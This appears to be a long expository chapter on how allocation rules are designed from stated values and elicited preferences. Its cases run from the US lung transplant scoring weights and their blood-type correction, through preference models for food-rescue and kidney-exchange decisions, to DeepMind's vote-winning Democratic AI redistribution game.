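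Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped search for the weights. Committees had usually picked weights, run a simulation and revised the weights if they disliked the result. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers reversed this order, so that the committee could state the outcomes it wanted and a program would look for weights to produce them. Because each simulation took a long time, they ran it on a random sample of weights and fitted simple equations that predict each outcome from the weights. A standard optimisation method could then find, within seconds, the weights that minimised predicted deaths while meeting limits on travel and on differences between groups.

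Their analysis suggested that 10 percent was a turning point for the weight on placement efficiency. Below it, lungs traveled farther without many more lives being saved, and above it, deaths rose considerably. Raising the weight for children above 20 percent made little difference to their chance of a transplant. The community exercise had suggested similar figures for both attributes, so the committee had two reasons for each choice.

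Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that the weights became design features of an optimisation exercise more than statements of values. This describes the weight on efficiency well, but someone still had to make value judgments about which outcome to minimise and which differences between groups to tolerate. Past practice helped to define how much inequality was acceptable, even though the committee had rejected it as a source of weights. In the example that Papalexopoulos and colleagues work through, the limits on differences in transplant rates by age, sex, height and blood type are the levels that existed under the old rules.

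### The weights the committee adopted

The network's board took up the proposal in December 2021, and the new system started on 9 March 2023. These are the adopted weights beside the earlier sets, with the committee's figure for hard-to-match patients corrected:

| Attribute | Inferred from the old rules | Community | Committee, September 2020 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 28% | 25% |
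| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Hard to match | 5% | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | none | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 15 percent for hard-to-match patients consists of 5 percent each for blood type, height and antibodies. The weight for efficiency is split equally between the cost of travel and its other burdens.

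The weight for survival rose the most above the members' own answers, from 10 to 25 percent. The change of measure, the simulations and the community's answers all supported an increase. Prior living donors kept a weight of 5 percent, although most members had wanted to give them nothing and the community's answers suggested about 12 percent. Miller and Alcorn note that several of the network's committees had supported some priority for these donors over the years, and that transplant professionals find it useful when talking to people considering donation. The 5 percent was a compromise between the lung committee and a wider institution that wanted similar rules for every organ, rather than the result of a simulation.

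### An error in the points for blood type

Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients with other blood types. The old rules protected type O patients by generally offering lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new system dropped this preference, as the OPTN (2023) explained when it proposed a correction. Instead, it gave patients points based on how many donors their blood type ruled out.

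The committee used the same steep curve to assign points for blood type, height and antibodies. The curve reserves most of the points for patients who can accept almost no donors. A type O patient can accept about half of donors, so she received less than half of the five points available for blood type. The steepness of the curve was a choice about whom to help, although Miller and Alcorn wrote that the common curve turned an ethical discussion into one about "objective and measurable medical criteria." At a meeting in October 2020, UNOS staff had warned that a steep curve for antibodies would remove some of the priority for type O and type B patients if blood type used the same curve. Members voted 13 to 1 to keep blood type and antibodies separate, but the adopted policy combined them.

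The simulations had predicted fewer deaths among type O patients on the waiting list. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that these patients instead found it harder to get lungs because more type O lungs went to people with other blood types. The network said it had noticed the problem through routine monitoring. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correction followed the discovery of an error in the simulation used to develop the policy.

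The board approved new points on 22 September 2023, after two weeks of public comment, and they took effect five days later. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) lists 5 points for type O, 2.2382 for type B, 0.3032 for type A and none for type AB. The weight on blood type stayed at 5 percent throughout, so nobody in the public exercise or on the committee could have spotted the fault by looking only at the weights.

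### Results since then, and the other organs

*Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, covers the first three months after the correction. Lung transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6 percent, and the death rate on the waiting list stayed about the same or fell for every blood type. Three months is a short period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the correction's effect from that of other changes.

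Lungs also travelled farther than the simulation had predicted. The predicted median distance for the adopted weights was 353 nautical miles. The actual median rose from 193 under the old rules to 379 under the new ones, and then to 417 after the correction. The committee had accepted longer journeys in exchange for fewer deaths, but it had based that decision on the lower estimate.

Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University still found considerable inequality in access by blood type and height. According to Medical Laboratory Observer's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* (2024), they proposed replacing the separate scales with an estimate of how many compatible organs each patient could expect. This would account for patients whose two moderate disadvantages may add up to a severe one, such as short patients with type O blood.

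The weight on distance is in dispute again. Another study from the same two institutions, described in RT Magazine, found that location still affects access to lungs. It also modelled a recent amendment that gives proximity more weight. The results suggested that the amendment would reduce access to donors in every region and might displace nearly 24 percent of the highest-priority patients, with type O patients among those at greater risk of losing priority. The 10 percent in the table is the weight adopted in 2021 and may be out of date.

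The network planned to move every organ to continuous distribution, starting with lungs. Weimer's chapter, published in November 2025, discusses proposals for kidneys, pancreases and livers built around the same five goals as the lung score. It is unclear whether the kidney or liver proposal had taken effect by late 2026. The lung weights could not simply be reused for other organs. For example, kidneys tolerate travel better than lungs and often go by commercial flight, so moving them the same distance costs less. Prior donation may also deserve more weight for kidneys, because donating a kidney can cause the donor to need one later.

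## Learning a priority rule from people's judgments about food and kidneys

The Analytic Hierarchy Process produced trade-offs that the lung committee had not intended. Researchers can instead ask people to choose between two concrete candidates, such as two patients, and fit a statistical model to the choices, so that nobody has to weigh abstract considerations against each other. Two projects, one with a food charity and one on kidney exchanges, each turned such choices into an allocation rule and simulated its effects.

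### From choices to weights

The designers first decide which features of a candidate the model may use. Suppose a charity has a carload of food for one of two pantries, and the model considers the driver's travel time and the poverty rate in the pantry's neighbourhood. Like the lung score, the model's score is a weighted sum. With invented weights of −0.08 per minute and +0.06 per percentage point of poverty, the scores are:

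| Pantry | Travel time | Poverty rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 10 minutes | 15% | −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Hilltop | 25 minutes | 40% | −2.0 + 2.4 = 0.4 |

Hilltop has the higher score, but the model does not predict that the person will always choose it. It converts the gap between the scores, 0.3, into a probability:

P(Hilltop) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.3</sup>) = 0.57.

A gap of zero gives 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. This is the Bradley-Terry model, the two-candidate case of the formula that researchers fitted to the old lung lists. An equivalent version gives each candidate *i* a positive score *p<sub>i</sub>* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at *p<sub>i</sub>*/(*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*).

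In practice, the researchers know the person's answers and use a computer to find the weights that make those answers most probable. Suppose she chose Hilltop. The weights above gave that answer a probability of 57 percent. If travel time counted half as much, at −0.04 per minute, the scores would be 0.5 and 1.4, and the probability would be 71 percent. Her choice is therefore evidence for a lower weight on travel. If she later turns down a poor but distant pantry, that answer will raise the weight again. The computer multiplies the probabilities of all her answers and keeps the weights that give the largest product.

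The fitted weights have units, which the lung committee's percentages lacked. Under the first set of weights, one percentage point of poverty counts as much as 45 seconds of driving. But the method assumes that the person applies the same weights to every pair and departs from them only at random. It also cannot give weight to a consideration the designers left out.

### Models that vote on food donations

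412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to pantries, shelters and other organisations. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) describes how staff matched donations to recipients by hand. The work was so hurried that food often went to organisations the coordinator happened to remember or could reliably reach by phone. A fifth of the recipients received 70 percent of the donations.

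The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, and somebody had to decide how far volunteers should drive to reach organisations in greater need. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to decide. They recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six people from donor organisations. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for the people who ate the food, who did not take part because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the deliveries worked.

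Each participant chose one recipient from each of 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs, described by up to eight features. Besides travel time and poverty, these included the organisation's size, its clients' access to fresh food and the time since its last donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. In a second session, each participant wrote a scoring rule by assigning points to each feature. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their fitted model. The fifteen people who completed every session were each asked whether the fitted model or their written rule better represented their views. Ten picked the model and five picked the rule.

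The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs and reported results for 14 people. On average, the fitted models predicted 83 percent of a person's choices and the written rules predicted 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The fitted models' accuracy varied more, from 94 percent for a food pantry worker to 56 percent for one volunteer, whose written rule predicted 80 percent.

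The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his written rule, although it predicted only 76 percent of his choices, compared with 90 percent for the fitted model. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not from a series of individual decisions. One of the charity's staff got different priorities from the two methods. She thought about daily logistics when choosing between pairs and gave a lot of weight to travel time, but the rule she wrote favoured organisations serving poorer people. She kept the fitted model because she found it more realistic, but her case shows that the way researchers ask can change the values they find.

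To combine the models, Lee and colleagues had each one rank all the available recipients for every donation. A recipient earned the most points for a first place, one point fewer for a second place, and so on. This is the Borda rule, one of several voting rules that can produce different winners. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the researchers averaged the voting shares they proposed:

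| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Each staff member therefore had about five times the influence of someone from a recipient organisation. Participants said they gave staff more influence because staff ran the service and knew all of it.

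### Who would have received the food

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those of the charity's dispatchers:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
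| Gini index (0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more even distribution is the least impressive of these results, because it does not require a model of anyone's values. Choosing recipients at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. The participants' priorities show up in the shift towards poorer areas, which random choice did not produce. Food also travelled slightly less far, though the comparison may favour the model. The simulation checked that a recipient was open and handled the type of food on offer, but a real dispatcher also had to find one that would take the donation that day.

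Participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it. Eight of them came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. The staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations, and that volunteers cared less about short drives than expected. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because people had built it together.

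These opinions come from people who volunteered for the study and gave hours to it, so they are little evidence of whether a pantry that had no part in the design would accept its place in the ranking. Almost all the participants also liked that a human dispatcher would make the final choice from the software's top twelve recommendations. Lee and colleagues planned a field trial as their next step, and UT Austin's *Current Projects*, an undated web page, describes research on applying the method at a larger scale.

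### Public priorities in a kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor, such as a relative or friend, whose kidney their body would reject. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. Suppose two patients with type B blood each have a type A donor, and only one patient with type A blood has a type B donor. One of the type B patients can swap and the other must wait. Standard software chooses between them arbitrarily, depending on how its search happens to run.

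Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether public judgments could break such ties. They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour such as drinking 53 times, and general health 44 times. The researchers kept these three and dropped the next most common answer, dependants, which came up 18 times. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

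They then gave each of the three attributes two possible values, which makes eight patient profiles, and asked another 289 people to choose between all 28 pairs of profiles. The 8,092 answers produced these Bradley-Terry scores:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
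| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores predict that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer the first profile to the second with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81 percent. Freedman and colleagues warn that the scores do not mean saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

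A second version of the model gave each attribute its own weight. Skin cancer in remission multiplied a patient's score by 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13, and being 70 instead of 30 by 0.09. Age therefore counted most, followed by heavy drinking and then a history of cancer. The paper's table appears to have swapped the scores of three pairs of profiles. The multiplication works only when they are switched back, and the ranking then matches the one above.

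The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total patient score. In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard and adapted versions both matched about 62 percent of pairs. The standard version treated all eight profiles alike, while the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. For these patients, a rule that only breaks ties could greatly change the chance of getting a kidney.

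Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the profiles in the same order. The results hardly changed, so only the order had mattered. This is reassuring for anyone who doubts that a survey can measure moral weights precisely. But the order had large effects, and it came from people recruited on a crowdwork website who had no medical advice about, for example, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange.

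### The same question on different days

A fitted model represents a person's values only if those values persist after the survey. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, leaving 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

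Three of the six recurring pairs were easy, and people chose the same patient at least 99 percent of the time. The other three were meant to divide opinion. In one, patient A would gain more years of life than patient B (25 against 20) and had more elderly dependants, but B had waited longer for a kidney (seven years against five) and would be able to work longer hours. A was favoured in 63 percent of the answers. In the second study, people departed from their usual answer to the three contested pairs 12 to 14 percent of the time, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time they saw each of the six pairs.

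Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. People took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, and they rarely changed them when a window asked them to confirm. Answers varied most when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The correlation between the size of the gap in scores and the stability of the answer was 0.43. Part of that correlation may come from the method, because the researchers also used the recurring pairs to fit the weights.

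Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80 to 83 percent of all possible pairs, depending on the type of model. Models of different people agreed only slightly less, on 73 to 78 percent. However, each model was fitted to only 60 answers, and even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, the resulting models agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. The shortage of data could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions.

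### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Many did something like adding up points, and many picked weighing features from a list of strategies as the best description of their thinking. But they could not give exact weights, and their explanations often did not fit a weighted sum.

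Half of them used thresholds or otherwise did not give each unit of a feature equal weight. Some cared whether a patient had any children to support but not how many. A weighted sum has to count a second child as much as the first, so a model of such a person will wrongly favour a parent of two over a parent of one. Others thought dependants mattered only if they were young, ignored small differences, or decided hard cases by a single feature.

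People also gave the same feature weight for different reasons. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney (expected benefit), and others because they held the patient responsible for her illness (desert). A fitted model cannot separate these reasons. If doctors found that former drinkers did just as well after a transplant, only the second group would still have a reason to penalise them, but a model trained on both groups' judgments would keep the old penalty until somebody asked the questions again.

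Four of the 20 people changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Keswani and colleagues chose two of the three pairs from the earlier stability study because people had wavered over them, so the interviews may overstate how hesitant people are. Twenty people are too few to show how common each way of reasoning is, but the interviews do show that a model can predict many of a person's choices without reasoning as that person does.

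### When people would rather toss a coin

Most surveys of this kind require a choice. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, compared 60 people who had to choose between two kidney patients with 62 people who could also toss a coin. Both groups answered the same 15 questions:

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
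| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Allowed to toss a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People used the coin in 30 percent of their answers. When people had to choose, the more popular patients got 83 percent of the vote. If a designer assumed that people toss the coin when they have no preference, and counted each toss as half a vote for each patient, the result would be 77 percent, which is too low. Ignoring the tosses gives 89 percent, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70 percent of the tosses concealed a leaning towards the more popular patient, so many people apparently had a preference that they did not think should decide who got the kidney.

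In one of the researchers' examples, two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most tossed a coin when they were allowed to. A model trained on the forced choices would always rank the heavier drinker second because of a difference that most people considered too small to matter.

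In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations of indecision to each person's answers. In the simplest, people tend to toss a coin when two patients' scores are close, and a threshold sets how close. With a threshold of 1, the model predicts a coin toss 58 percent of the time if the scores are equal and 27 percent of the time if they are 2 points apart. This model fit best for 27 percent of the 106 people who ever used the coin. For another 21 percent, the best fit was a model in which people refuse to choose when both patients have strong claims. The usual model, which has no such threshold, fit best for only 5 percent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) has since tested language models on kidney choices too.

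### What better methods can repair

Inconsistent answers do not by themselves refute the method, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for them. Under the model, someone chooses the higher-scoring patient about 86 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1.8, and less often when the gap is smaller. The finding that people waver most over close cases broadly fits this pattern. This inconsistency makes the weights harder to estimate, but collecting more answers can compensate.

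A group's majority choice can also stay the same when individual members change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues did not test this, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose their 52 participants voted on a pair of patients each day, and each person's answers varied independently of the others'. On the pair that split the answers 63 to 37, patient A would win almost every day. On another pair, which split them 53 to 47, the favourite would fail to win a majority about one day in three. A large public survey would give a more stable result, but it would still depend on whom the researchers asked.

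Treating inconsistency as noise causes trouble when the system acts on the scores. In the pantry example, the model gave Hilltop a 57 percent chance of being chosen. Software that ranks pantries by score will send the food to Hilltop every time, which turns a slight preference into a fixed rule. Letting people abstain when a case is too close to call helps, because the software can then hold a lottery or pass the case to a person. The designers still have to decide what an abstention means, since someone who finds two patients equally deserving may welcome a lottery, but someone who lacks information may want a doctor to find out more.

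Richer models could capture thresholds and exceptions, but fitting them takes more answers than most people are willing to give. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks, decision trees and curved scales for the food charity. The curved scales matched the shape of people's preferences better than the simple weighted sum did, but the weighted sum predicted new choices best because each person had answered so few questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys, so that researchers can ask people about their thresholds instead of inferring them.

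They also recommend deliberation, including citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. The food project offers some support for this. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing his rule, he decided that size should not matter, then checked this view against new pairs. A considered change like this is better evidence of what a person values than the inconsistent answers before it. But participants in the stability study answered alone, without discussion, so it is uncertain how much steadier their answers would be after deliberation. The format of deliberation can also affect what people consider, as it did for the staff member who thought about driving times in one session and poverty in the next.

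### Finding a fairness criterion with a few questions

Instead of asking about patients or pantries, researchers can ask people to compare whole systems. This is the idea behind metric elicitation, which tries to find the formula by which a person judges a predictor. Suppose an official cares about a predictor's overall error rate and about the gap in false negative rates between two groups. The method assumes that she prefers whichever system has the lower value of

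(1 − *λ*) × error rate + *λ* × gap,

where *λ* is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that says how much the gap matters to her. The researcher first offers her one system with an error rate of 10 percent and a gap of 8 points, and another with an error rate of 13 percent and a gap of 5 points. If she picks the second, her *λ* must be above 0.5. The next question offers the same first system against one with an error rate of 13 percent and a gap of 7 points, which tests whether her *λ* is above 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions locate *λ* to within about a thousandth.

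This efficiency depends on strong assumptions about the official. She must have a fixed *λ*, understand what the error rates mean for the people affected, and answer correctly every time. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and a basic version cannot correct the mistake. If she answered wrongly 14 percent of the time, as people did with one of the contested kidney pairs, she would get all ten questions right only about 22 percent of the time. The questions also become harder for her as the search closes in on the point where she is indifferent. A researcher can repeat each question and take the most common answer, but this means asking many more questions.

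The researcher chooses the formula. In the example, somebody had already decided to compare false negative rates instead of false positive rates, and only between those two groups. An official who thinks the sickest patient should always come first, regardless of group, could answer all ten questions and end up with a precise value of *λ* that is unrelated to her view. Some researchers do ask people about the criteria themselves, and Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Srivastava and colleagues of people's preferences among several group fairness criteria.

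## A redistribution rule designed by a machine to win votes

The food charity and kidney projects mostly assumed that a rule adds up weighted features, and looked for the weights. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, left the form of the rule open too. In a method they called Democratic AI, they asked people which of two rules they would rather play under, and had software search for a rule that would win the vote. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the method on a game in which the players produce the money they later share, so the rule affects how much there is to share as well as who gets it.

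### An investment game

Four people play online for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, keeps as many as she likes and puts the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the players. One person, the head player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. Players get their positions at random and receive the same number of coins every round. They earn a bonus that depends on how many coins they end up with.

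The machine's rule had three main rivals, each representing a position in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player her own contribution plus 60 percent. The liberal egalitarian rule takes account of what people started with. It divides the fund in proportion to *ρ*, the fraction of her endowment that each player contributed, so player *i* receives

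1.6 × (total contributions) × *ρ<sub>i</sub>*/(*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + *ρ*₃ + *ρ*₄).

These are the payouts in an invented round with 28.8 coins to share:

| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head player | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7.2 | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| Second | 4 | 4 (100%) | 7.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Third | 4 | 3 (75%) | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
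| Fourth | 4 | 1 (25%) | 7.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the fourth player does best. She ends the round with 10.2 coins, including the three she kept, because she shares in what the others contributed. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to keep coins back but preserves the head player's advantage. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player gets back less than she put in, so she would have done better to keep all ten coins.

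In an experiment with 756 people, players responded to these incentives. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the head player did not.

### Simulated players and simulated voters

Training a rule directly on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers used neural networks to simulate players. They trained the networks on pilot games with about 4,000 people to predict a player's next contribution from the game so far.

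The substitutes also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid her relative to her endowment. The researchers therefore set the probability that a simulated player prefers rule A to rule B at

P(A) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.4(*a* − *b*)</sup>),

where *a* and *b* are her total payouts under the two rules, each divided by the coins she receives per round. If a player with 4 coins a round gets 4 coins more under A over the whole game, she votes for A 80 percent of the time. A head player needs 10 coins more to be equally likely to do so. An extra coin therefore wins more support from a poorer player than from a richer one.

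Another neural network, the designer, took the players' endowments and contributions and divided the fund into four shares. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step towards a higher score. The score was the number of votes its rule was expected to win against a rival rule. They chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the rival because it had beaten other mixtures of the three philosophies in a tournament decided by simulated voters. They then tested the trained designer on new people, added those games to the data and repeated the process.

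### The rule that emerged

The final rule is close to liberal egalitarianism, but it pays almost nothing to a player who contributes less than about half of her endowment. A neural network computes the shares, so the rule has no exact formula. Excluding the fourth player in the example and dividing the fund among the others by the liberal egalitarian rule gives a rough approximation of the payouts: 10.5, 10.5, 7.9 and 0.

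In this sketch, the head player gets back slightly more than she put in, so she does better by contributing everything than by keeping everything. The fourth player ends the round with the three coins she kept, but she would have had about nine if she had contributed all four.

Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the designer network no memory, so the payouts depended only on the current round. This made the rule simple enough to plot and describe in words.

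### How people voted

In the main experiment, each group played ten rounds under the machine's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a final set of paid rounds. The supplement to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), breaks down the machine's share of the vote by endowment:

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
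|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| All votes | 66% of 776 | 61% of 740 | 54% of 1,768 |

The published paper gives 1,744 votes for the last comparison, which would make the machine's share 54.5 percent instead of 53.8. But the breakdown adds up to 1,768, which fits the paper's total number of participants. The paper's figure of 2,508 people for this experiment appears to leave out the 776 who compared the machine's rule with the strict egalitarian one.

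The machine's rule lost to the liberal egalitarian rule where endowments were most unequal. The paper's text combines that case with the next most unequal one, which gives the machine's rule 47 percent of the vote, and reports no reliable difference between the two rules. So the machine's overall win over the liberal egalitarian rule, its strongest rival, was narrow, and much of it came from groups in which everyone had the same endowment.

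Another test compared the rule with one trained on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. That alternative paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player in each group soon stopped contributing, so everyone had less to share. Of 736 people, 57 percent preferred the original rule.

The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees to divide the fund, paying them £2 for each vote they won. The machine's rule was preferred to the human referees' choices by 62 percent of voters in games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The referees gave poorer players too little reward for contributing a large part of their endowment. They had only three full practice games and a short refresher, while the network had trained on about five million simulated games under its own rule.

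### What the researchers had already decided

Koster and colleagues write that their approach relieves AI researchers of "the burden of choosing a domain-specific objective." It relieved them of writing the payout rule, but they still settled most of the value specification:

| Part of the value specification | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| The aim, which was to win votes | The researchers |
| Whose votes count, and how much | The researchers, who gave each of the four players one vote |
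| What the rule may take into account | The researchers, who allowed endowments and current contributions |
| What simulated voters care about | The researchers, based on pilot votes |
| Which rule to beat in training | Simulated votes, from a range the researchers defined |
| How to trade equality against rewards for contributing | The system |
| How much a player must contribute to be paid | The system |
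| Whether to use the rule in public policy | Left to human policymakers |

A follow-up, *HCMD-zero* (2022), describes a training loop that doesn't require researchers to choose rivals. They collect games and votes, model the players, improve the rule and start again. The first participants compared two copies of a random rule, according to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the same researchers. The copies behaved differently by chance, so the votes gave the software something to learn from. After about seven cycles, the learned rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

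### A shared pool that can run out

In a later experiment, described in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained software to maximise the total amount players kept, and players did not vote. Their game has a pool of at most 200 units. In each round, a rule hands out units to four players, who return as many as they like, and the returned units grow by 40 percent. If the rule hands out the whole pool each round, players must return about 71 percent of it to keep the pool from shrinking. The game ends when the pool is empty.

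The researchers tested each rule on 40 groups for up to 40 rounds. Under equal shares, most pools ran out, and only 5 percent of games finished with all four players still active. Another rule gave players shares in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round. It kept 60 percent of games going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. The learned rule kept 65 percent of games going, just over half of them with all four players. In total, players kept about two and a half times as much under the learned rule as under the proportional one.

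The learned rule divided units more equally when the pool was full. When a player returned too little, it typically cut her off for one to five rounds, then made her a generous offer. The researchers imitated this with a formula they could explain. Each player receives a mixture of an equal share, with weight *w*, and a proportional share, with weight 1 − *w*, where

*w* = (units in the pool/200)<sup>22</sup>.

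A player who returned nothing in the previous round receives 50 units if the pool is full, about 15 if it holds 190, about 4 if it holds 180 and almost nothing if it holds 150.

The formula produced about as much for the players as the learned rule and divided it more equally. A retrained version of the software later produced more than the formula, but with greater inequality. Players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and they were more willing to play under it again. However, the researchers had explained how the formula worked, while they told players under the learned rule only the software's goal, so players may have preferred the formula partly because they could understand it.

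Newer work extends the idea to other games and other kinds of software. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies networks in which each person is also a local pool. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) uses language models to write rules for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, and scores the rules on utility and fairness.

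In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers. They instructed it to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax. The researchers thus chose a weighting that counted the utility of someone earning $20,000 five times as much as that of someone earning $100,000. In one version, the workers voted each year on whether to replace the model that set the taxes. The workers were also language models, so the results are weak evidence of what people would accept.

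### When a majority votes against a minority

A rule that maximises votes can harm people whose votes are not needed. Koster and colleagues raise this objection, known as the tyranny of the majority. They reply that it is less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and that designers could add protections for minorities to the objective, like those often found in law.

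The game also gave the minority some bargaining power. The rule that neglected the head player lost because the others needed her contributions. But people who need a kidney or a home often have nothing comparable to withhold. Suppose four districts of equal size share 24 hours of home nursing, and each can use more than it gets. An equal division gives each district 6 hours. If everyone votes for whichever division gives their own district more, a division that gives three districts 8 hours and the fourth none beats the equal one by three votes to one. Excluding the fourth district doesn't reduce the total supply, so the majority loses nothing by it.

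A guaranteed minimum would help. With a floor of 4 hours per district, the fourth district gets 4 and the others can get at most 6.7 each. But somebody has to set the floor, and software that maximises votes will tend to push the minority down to it. The minority's protection therefore depends on a fairness criterion that doesn't come from the vote.

In DeepMind's experiment, the designer network could not distinguish players by number, so it could not adopt a rule such as "never pay player 2." But its inputs included the players' endowments, so it could still treat the only rich player differently from everyone else.

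### Voting for a rule and judging it fair

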